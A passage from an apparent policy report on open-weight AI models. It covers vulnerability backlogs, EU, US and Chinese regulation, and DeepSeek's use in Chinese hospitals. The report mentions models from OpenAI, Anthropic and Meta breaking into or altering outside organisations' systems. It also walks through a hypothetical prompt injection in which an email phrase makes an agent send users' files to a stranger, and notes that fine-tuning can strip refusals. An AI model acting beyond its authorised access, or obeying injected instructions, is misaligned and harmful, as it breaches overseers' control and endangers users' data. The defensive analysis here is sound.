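The later figures are not much better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities after almost five months. Of these, 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public record and 202 were marked as fixed. At that pace, the rest would take about three and a half more years to reach the record. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details.

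The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers assessed, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. But people can't yet repair flaws nearly as fast as AI finds them. About seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a successor to Mythos Preview in the British tests. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the repairs installed, which seems the right response.

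Open-weight developers can also give defenders a head start, but so far it has been short. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying the weights by only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Repairing one serious flaw takes about that long, and users then need more time to install the repair.

### The American clearinghouse

In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and government agencies pool the flaws they find. It is meant to check the reported flaws, avoid duplicate scanning, and tell defenders which to repair first. The Treasury and the departments responsible for homeland security and defence developed it with industry.

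This addresses a weakness of Glasswing, where several teams may report the same flaw to an overworked volunteer. But *Gold Eagle Initiative*, an August note from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, says that the system was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it.

Gold Eagle may also affect who gets early access to new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an anonymous source told CNBC the White House would use Gold Eagle to approve which companies could try them. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. If the source is right, foreign maintainers of widely used software could lose access to the best tools for repairing it, which would leave American users exposed too.

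A commentary published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors and concentrate on cybersecurity. It is probably right that governments can't keep these models from bad actors permanently, but a delay still gives software maintainers time to fix more vulnerabilities.

### Screening DNA orders

Society can also prepare for biological misuse, for example by screening DNA orders, which Tse and colleagues count as part of societal resilience. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological weapon may still need to buy synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check the customer before filling a suspicious order.

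Screening works the same way whether the buyer used V4 Pro, a closed model or a textbook, and fine-tuning a model cannot disable it. It fails if a supplier doesn't screen, if the sequence is dangerous but unlike any on the list, or if the attacker can get the organism some other way.

### Which tools depend on the user?

The tools below run from those that need least cooperation from the person using the model to those that need most:

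| Tool | Who acts | What the model's user has to do for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and screening DNA orders | Software maintainers and owners, DNA suppliers | Nothing |
| Filtering requests and closing accounts | Hosting company | Use a host that makes these checks |
| Cutting off rented processors | Cloud company | Rent them, and attract attention |
| Replacing the model in a product | Software vendor | Keep using the product |
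| Removing a download | Hosting site | Not have a copy already or look elsewhere |
| Tracing a modified model | Researchers, hosting sites | Publish the file without disguising its origin |
| Licence restrictions | Developer, courts | Obey, or be easy to find and worth suing |
| Corrected weights | Developer | Install them |
| Content labels and published filters | Developer | Leave them switched on |

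A tool's place in this order is a poor guide to its usefulness. Corrected weights are near the bottom, but they are the best remedy for a hospital that wants its model to work safely. Software repairs work without the attacker's cooperation, but they depend on many other people, since a repair protects only the computers on which someone installs it.

### A flaw found a month after release

Suppose a developer publishes a model the size of V4 Pro. A month later, a researcher finds that a certain phrase in an email makes any agent built on the model send its user's files to a stranger. By then other people have compressed the model, fine-tuned it and built it into products.

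| Who | First day | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filters the phrase on its own service and privately warns large hosts | Publishes corrected weights and a warning | Tests later models for the same flaw |
| Hosting companies | Filter the phrase | Switch to the corrected weights | Replace customers' modified versions |
| Download sites | Help the developer contact known users | Put a warning on the original and known copies | Trace and label further descendants |
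| Software vendors | Turn off the affected feature | Update the product | Check older products |
| Self-hosting organisations | Nothing, unless someone warns them | Filter the phrase or stop the agent, then test the new weights | Install the new weights, or forget |

The hardest decision on the first day is whether to warn the public. A warning would reach users who host the model themselves, but it would also give attackers the phrase. The finder of a flaw in ordinary software can wait until a repair exists, but the developer of an open-weight model may need days to train and test one, and anyone with the weights could find the phrase in the meantime. It would make sense to warn the large hosts first and publish the details with the corrected version.

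Suppose 10,000 organisations use the model, 7,000 of them through hosts that fix the problem within a week. If 40 per cent of the other 3,000 install the new weights in that week, 1,800 organisations are still exposed at the end of it. If 80 per cent have installed them after a year, 600 are still exposed.

All of this assumes users want the flaw gone. If the researcher had instead found that the model was unexpectedly good at breaking into a common type of hospital server, attackers would keep using the old weights. Hosting companies could still filter such requests on the first day, but a lasting fix would have to come from the server's manufacturer and would protect only the hospitals that installed it.

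## What do the European Union, the United States and China require of open-weight releases?

None of the three has a general ban on publishing weights. The European Union requires the most of developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The US federal government requires nothing of developers before they publish weights, though California does if the model is large enough. China regulates the services its residents use rather than downloads of weights, and it encourages open release while keeping the power to stop it. Most government bans on DeepSeek apply to its app, which sends data to China, rather than to its weights.

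### Who has duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission enforces these rules. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets terms like "provider", but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

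A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset, so most well-known open-weight models qualify.

Uploading a model that can be downloaded in the EU counts as placing it on the market there. In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer as the provider even when another company runs the download site. DeepSeek, not Hugging Face, is therefore the provider of V4. De Gregorio notes that the law therefore reaches developers worldwide, since a model published on Hugging Face is available in Europe.

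DeepSeek also remains the provider if a European software company builds V4 into a product, because its MIT licence doesn't exclude distribution or use in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes both, the company selling the product takes over the provider's duties for a model it didn't train.

### What the open-source exemption is worth

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page and the FAQ. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

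| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| A public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
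| Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

Every provider still has two duties concerning training data, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to produce them. The training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow an official template. The few words about data in V4's model card would hardly be enough.

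To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The MIT licence clearly meets these terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because the guidelines exclude licences that charge users above a certain size. A licence may still include proportionate safety restrictions.

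This is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. In early 2025, when the meaning was still unclear, De Gregorio argued that a strict reading would deny the exemption to nearly every well-known open model, while a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. The Commission has chosen a fairly loose reading and relies on the systemic-risk rule to cover dangerous models.

The exemption from appointing a representative seems the least sensible of the three. The other two rest on the idea that an open release already provides much of the information. But publishing weights does not give the Commission someone to contact in Europe, and a Chinese developer may have no one there.

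### Is V4 Pro above the systemic-risk threshold?

The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for pre-training:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Later training, such as the work on V4's specialist models, also counts towards the total, and it very probably added the further 3 per cent or so that would put V4 Pro over the threshold. By the same estimate, V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

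A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is still less capable than the most advanced models. DeepSeek would have some evidence for this, since CAISI put the V4 Pro preview eight months behind the American frontier. The duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are great enough.

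Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. De Gregorio, writing about a draft of the accompanying code of practice, objected that many of these measures do little once the weights are public. This is true of theft protection and monitoring later use, but testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because the release can't be undone.

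The duties began on 2 August 2025 and apply in full to V4, which came out in April 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duties began, such as R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Modified models

The European Commission says someone who fine-tunes an open model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

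For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third of the training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H200 processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, this would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost roughly $8 million at $3.60 an hour. The threshold is meant to exclude modifiers such as a hospital that fine-tunes V4 Pro on discharge letters, which will use far less compute. A modifier that exceeds the threshold would only have to document its own changes and data, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

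Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than adding capabilities. A person who publishes a version of V4 Pro without safeguards has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal, but has used far less computing than the test requires. Under the guidelines, the test is indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and may change its approach. A test based on how a modification affects the model's safeguards would fit the risk better, but would be harder to apply to thousands of anonymous uploads.

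### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

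A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed it by early August 2026, but no Chinese developer of large models had. The labelling duties themselves are compulsory and have no general exemption for open-source systems. Huxiu suggests that Chinese companies also face pressure from Beijing, which could restrict the export of frontier weights if they comply closely with European rules.

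### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

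The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's company represents AI providers in Europe, so this is first-hand knowledge, but the article doesn't name the recipients. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, from whistleblowers and from companies that build on other developers' models.

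The publicly known cases involve closed models. During the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office questioned both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The AI Office asked for further details in November, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

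It is uncertain how far the powers extend, and legal experts were questioning this in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). One difficulty is that the law generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when the OpenAI incident happened (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The exemption no longer covers an open-weight model once it is published, but the model is then difficult to recall. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (KIberblick, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could obey such an order by switching off access in Europe. DeepSeek could take down its own download page but could not remove the copies other people already have.

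Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI safety unit had about 40 in October. An open letter in November asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their own models. Open weights make some of this checking easier because the AI Office can test the published model without the developer's help, but it can't work out the training compute or the contents of the training data from the weights.

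Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. Such material is the best-documented harm from open models. Gao lists the ban among the amendment's changes. The ban should help against apps and websites that openly offer to generate this material, but it won't stop someone who already has an image generator on a laptop.

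### The American order of June 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to test a model or get permission before releasing it. The main federal measure is *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and deciding when one counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

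A May draft of the executive order would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order explicitly creates no licensing or permit requirement for publishing or distributing models (Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

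On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies its testing framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. It excludes open-weight models, though the government may review them later if one represents a breakthrough. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, and companies may disagree with the White House about what "state-of-the-art" means. Taking part is voluntary, but some industry representatives think releasing a model without the review would be risky.

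### Should the tests include open-weight models?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues against exempting open-weight models from the US government's review framework. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the industry's campaign against a ban "overshot its mark". For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the framework, publishing the weights would exempt version 1.2 from a review that version 1.1 would face.

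Testing an open model is useful even though anyone can later remove its safeguards, because a test can measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That result still holds after release. MacCarthy argues instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, so the risk of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This argument is weaker because the operator of a closed model can at least withdraw the fine-tuned version.

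A practical argument for the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones in cybersecurity by several months, so rules limited to state-of-the-art models would cover few open ones anyway. But the lag is an average, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in British tests. A rule based on capability would not cover weaker open models, so they would not need an exemption. It still wouldn't have led to a check of Kimi before its release, because Moonshot has no obligation to show its models to the American government.

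### California and New York

Some states have gone further. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

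SB 53 covers open-weight releases because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. But V4 Pro's training compute was roughly a tenth of the law's threshold, so the law will affect a very large model from Meta sooner than it affects DeepSeek. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

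In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have been much harder on open models than SB 53. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms. De Gregorio argues that such a duty indirectly favours closed models, because their developers can monitor use after release. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, which is as easy for open-weight developers as for closed ones.

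These laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### American measures against Chinese models

The US government has considered several ways to limit Chinese models and adopted few of them:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
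| Ban on Chinese open models | Under consideration in August 2026, not adopted by 20 November |
| Sanctions for copying American models | Threatened in July 2026, not imposed by 20 November |
| Entity List | Zhipu, now Z.AI, has been on it since January 2025 |
| Ban on DeepSeek's AI in the Pentagon | In the defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |

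In August, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was considering a ban despite protests from NVIDIA and other companies. By 20 November, officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

The Entity List is a poor tool for limiting open weights. It restricts what American companies may export to a foreign organisation, such as advanced chips, but doesn't prevent Americans from downloading that organisation's models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its emergency in July even though the model's developer, Zhipu, was on the list. The Pentagon ban is more effective within its narrow field because it covers AI that DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs.

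Under the disclosure plan, companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources describe the plan as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger business or Beijing. Airbnb, one of the companies it would affect, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen but says it uses Chinese models only through approved American hosts. A notice saying only that a company uses Chinese models wouldn't tell customers where a model is hosted, which matters more to their privacy than where it was made. It also wouldn't tell them whether the company had retrained the model, as Thomson Reuters says it did with Qwen.

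Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. One of them, John Moolenaar, says that risks remain even when a company runs the model on its own computers. He is right about hidden flaws and political slant, but self-hosting does address the transfer of data to China. The government's own practice is inconsistent, since Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

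The US administration's most recent national security technology strategy, a 24-page document from August, names AI as a critical technology but doesn't mention open weights (Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission may mean little, since the document describes its lists as incomplete and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

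#### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on another's output. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", and the FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The Chinese embassy in Washington objects to what it calls the politicising of technology. Supporters of a ban use the dispute as one of their main arguments, but it has little to do with open weights, because a laboratory can distil a closed model through a hosted service whether or not it releases its own model's weights.

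### China: control of services, support for openness

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Operators must use lawfully obtained training data, prevent forbidden content and, if the service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register their algorithm. The rules don't cover developers that offer no such service. DeepSeek must therefore follow them for its chatbot, but they don't require a separate permit to publish weights for people abroad.

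China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add visible labels to AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. As in Europe, users who host a model themselves can leave the labels out.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025. The framework treats open release as a source of risk because models built on a base model inherit its flaws. It is guidance that developers are not legally required to follow. Company policies, such as DeepSeek's rules for withholding weights, currently go further than anything the state has published on open release.

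The Chinese government also promotes open release. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking this as unconditional support. Xi also called in the speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, which predates large language models. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided what to do when they conflict.

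Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, and infers that it didn't consider V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Publishing weights has brought China customers and prestige, and has been an inexpensive way to respond to American chip controls. Webster thinks a crackdown is unlikely, although some observers expect one once dissidents can use the models, because the authorities already monitor the platforms that dissidents would need to reach an audience.

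A cyber threat to China itself seems more likely to prompt Beijing to limit open-weight releases. When Webster wrote in August, British and American tests had found the top Chinese models well behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. Since then, Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax's M4 has found serious flaws in widely used software, some of which Chinese companies presumably run. Beijing has not announced any limits, but it now has more reason to consider them.

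### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Many governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, and news reports often called these measures bans on "DeepSeek" without distinguishing the app from the model. Most of them were about the personal or official data that the app sends to servers in China:

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
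| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Government agencies may not use DeepSeek's service |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | No DeepSeek app on state devices |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | No DeepSeek products on federal government systems and devices |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea | New downloads of the app suspended, until 28 April |
| 9 July 2025 | Czech Republic | No DeepSeek products in the state administration |

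After South Korea issued such an order, DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to the country's app stores about ten weeks later. This kind of order works because the company runs the service and wants to keep its users.

The data concerns don't apply when a hospital runs V4 on its own server with no connection to DeepSeek. The Czech cybersecurity agency left locally run open models out of its warning for this reason. The Pentagon ban makes no such exception, and a military may have good reasons to be stricter, since a backdoor hidden in the weights would also be present in a local copy. For an ordinary public body, a ban on the app doesn't settle whether it may run the model. That depends on the wording, because a ban on "products" could cover either the app or the model.

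### A rule at home and a download abroad

For a release by DeepSeek, the three governments have very different powers:

| Government | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China | Can forbid DeepSeek to publish | Can control Chinese download sites and services |
| EU | Can require risk assessments and fine DeepSeek for ignoring them | Can order DeepSeek to withdraw the model from the EU market |
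| US | Has no binding requirement for DeepSeek | Can restrict American download sites, cloud companies and government users |

Only the government of the developer's home country can reliably stop a release before it happens. The EU's fines matter to companies with money or customers in Europe, which Chinese developers increasingly have. Siemens, for example, is building Qwen into its industrial software, according to Huxiu. A small laboratory with neither could ignore the fines, and Europeans could still download its model. American export controls don't prevent this either, since they generally exempt technology that is already public.

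MacCarthy thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of enforcing a ban on models that fail a safety test. Most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy expects a ban to push the models underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't use them. That is probably true, but someone planning to attack a power grid would need only one copy, and foreign sites would still offer it.

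MacCarthy concedes that the real obstacle is foreign companies and servers, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared interests such as preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons. Requiring all models to pass the same tests before they enter the American market would give the US government something to bargain with. The EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but has so far failed to persuade President Trump. China would be the most important party to an agreement because Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, and only the Chinese government can block their release in advance.

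## How are hospitals using DeepSeek and other open-weight models, and how safe is it?

Hundreds of Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release in January 2025, usually on their own servers and often without publishing any test results. Far fewer staff use the models than the number of installations suggests. On exam questions and real patient records, R1 does about as well as closed models of the same period, but researchers have hardly tested whether patients fare better when hospitals use it. The main dangers, as with any language model, are invented facts and doctors who stop checking the output. Self-hosting mostly shifts the job of guarding against these dangers to the hospital.

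### Installing a model in a hospital

A hospital first chooses a size. Besides the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek published smaller "distilled" versions. These are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers, so a hospital with the 32-billion version is really running a retrained Qwen. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, estimated the cost of each size and recorded what ten hospitals outside the national top 20 had installed by March 2025:

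| Parameters | Graphics processors | Cost per year (yuan) | Hospitals using only this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | One RTX 3090 | 50,000–100,000 | 0 |
| 32 billion | One RTX 4090 | 100,000–300,000 | 4 |
| 70 billion | One A100 | 400,000–1 million | 3 |
| 671 billion | Eight A100s | 2 million or more (about $300,000) | 2 |

The tenth hospital ran both the 32-billion and the 70-billion version. The estimates are rough, and at least one hardware figure must be wrong. Lv and colleagues list 160 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full model, but its 671 billion parameters take up 336 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. At least one of the researchers also works for Digital Health China, a company that builds such systems. The pattern is still plausible. Five of the six top-20 hospitals that named a size used the full model, while most of the others used a smaller one. Test results for the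 full R1 are therefore a poor guide to how well the models in many ordinary hospitals perform.

Technicians then download the weights and load them onto a server in the building. Some hospitals instead buy an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with DeepSeek already installed. A hospital could also rent a hosted copy, which costs less at first, but every hospital in the survey that disclosed its method ran the model locally. They did so partly because of government policy and partly because it is difficult to remove identifying details from patient records, which a hospital would have to do before sending them elsewhere.

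The model has no information about a patient until a program fetches the notes and test results from the record system and adds them to the prompt. Peking University Third Hospital has connected both the full R1 and a distilled version to its medical systems in this way.

Many hospitals also want answers to follow current guidelines, which may not be in the model's training data. They usually use retrieval, in which a program splits the guidelines into short passages and stores each with a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the program finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The hospital can replace an outdated guideline in minutes without changing the model's weights, and the doctor can read the passage behind an answer. The People's Liberation Army General Hospital has built a local knowledge base for its model. *Application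 and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* suggests combining retrieval with versions as small as 1.5 billion parameters in clinics that can't afford more. Answers can still be wrong if the program fetches the wrong passage or the model misreads one.

Fine-tuning a model on the hospital's own cases is less common, judging by what hospitals disclose. It requires clean data and staff who can repeat the safety tests afterwards.

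The last step is showing the model's output to doctors. Earlier medical AI often required them to open a separate program. In some community health centres, prompts now appear inside the record system they already use, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital were at first reluctant to use its model, Med-Go, because an answer could take 20 to 40 seconds (China Daily, *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals*, 2026).

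### How many hospitals, and how much use?

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's top 100 hospitals for DeepSeek installations. The first hospital announced one on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1 came out. The researchers found 37 installations within a month of that announcement and 58 by late June, at 48 hospitals.

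National counts of hospitals using DeepSeek rose just as quickly. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, counted nearly 90 large hospitals. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported at least 300 hospitals of all kinds by early March. By 3 May the total had passed 820, according to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

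An announcement that a hospital has installed a model is weak evidence that the hospital uses it. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes vendors who advertised an installation as finished before they had adapted the system. It also reports that machines in large hospitals could not always serve enough people at once, that small hospitals had outdated computer systems, and that few customers bought a second machine.

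Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. About 43 per cent reported that their institution had installed DeepSeek, and the share was twice as high in eastern China as in the west. But 80 per cent had never used it to write clinical notes. Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracts people interested in the subject, so use among all doctors could be lower. But the survey question covered only notes, and some respondents may use DeepSeek for other work.

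Of the 58 hospital installations that Jiang and colleagues found, 60 per cent were meant to help with diagnosis, 50 per cent with clinical paperwork, 48 per cent with appointments and 40 per cent with choosing treatments or drugs. Only 36 per cent of the announcements mentioned any assessment beforehand, 9 per cent mentioned a risk, and none explained how the hospital had tested the model. Hospitals that published a figure claimed 90 to 100 per cent accuracy in diagnosis, whereas academic studies that checked DeepSeek against a known answer found 62 to 89 per cent. Some hospitals may have tested more than they disclosed, but the first installations came too soon after R1's release for a thorough trial.

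In 2026 leading hospitals moved toward their own systems. West China Hospital in Chengdu combines more than ten general models with over 50 specialised ones. The hospital says its system drafted more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. China Daily does not identify the underlying models, so these results can't be attributed to open-weight models. East Hospital's Med-Go has spread to 46 community health centres in Shanghai and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere.

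Outside China, published work on DeepSeek in medicine consists mostly of tests. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 371 papers from January to November 2025, including 52 from Turkey and 48 from the United States, but found real-world use emerging mainly in China. Hospitals elsewhere can also choose other open-weight models, such as Google's MedGemma, a family of models for medical text and images. Google publishes MedGemma as a starting point that developers must adapt and validate for their own purpose.

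### Exam questions and written cases

The easiest way to test a medical model is to give it an exam. Tordjman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks*, a study in *Nature Medicine*, compared R1 with OpenAI's closed model o1 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The results for the first two were:

| Task | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | 92% | 95% |
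| Case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 57% | 55% |
| Cases from the Médicilline database | 74% | 76% |
| Judging from scans whether a tumour has grown or shrunk | 74% | 81% |
| Quality of scan report summaries, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant, and both favour o1. Evaluators rated R1's reasoning more accurate (3.6 against 3.2). Llama scored 83 per cent on the licensing questions, so R1 was well ahead of an open model of comparable size.

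A second comparison in *Nature Medicine* that year, by Sandmann, Hegselmann and colleagues, used 125 standardised patient cases. According to the summary in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek's models also do well in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 92 per cent on China's medical licensing exam, against 87 per cent for GPT-4o.

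Exam results exaggerate how useful a model would be on a ward. In Tordjman's study, R1's accuracy fell from 92 per cent on licensing questions to 57 per cent on the harder cases, though both were written tests. Exam writers include mostly relevant facts, while a real patient record contains many irrelevant ones and has many gaps. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) also argues that near-perfect exam scores poorly reflect the variety of clinical work.

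### Real patient records

Yang and colleagues tested seven versions of DeepSeek and GPT models on records from ten Chinese hospitals. The records covered 14 specialties and came from January 2025, so they could not have been in the training data. For 47 patients, the models were given the admission note with the diagnosis removed and asked to make a diagnosis. Specialists, who did not know which model had written each answer, compared the answers with diagnoses that other doctors had checked.

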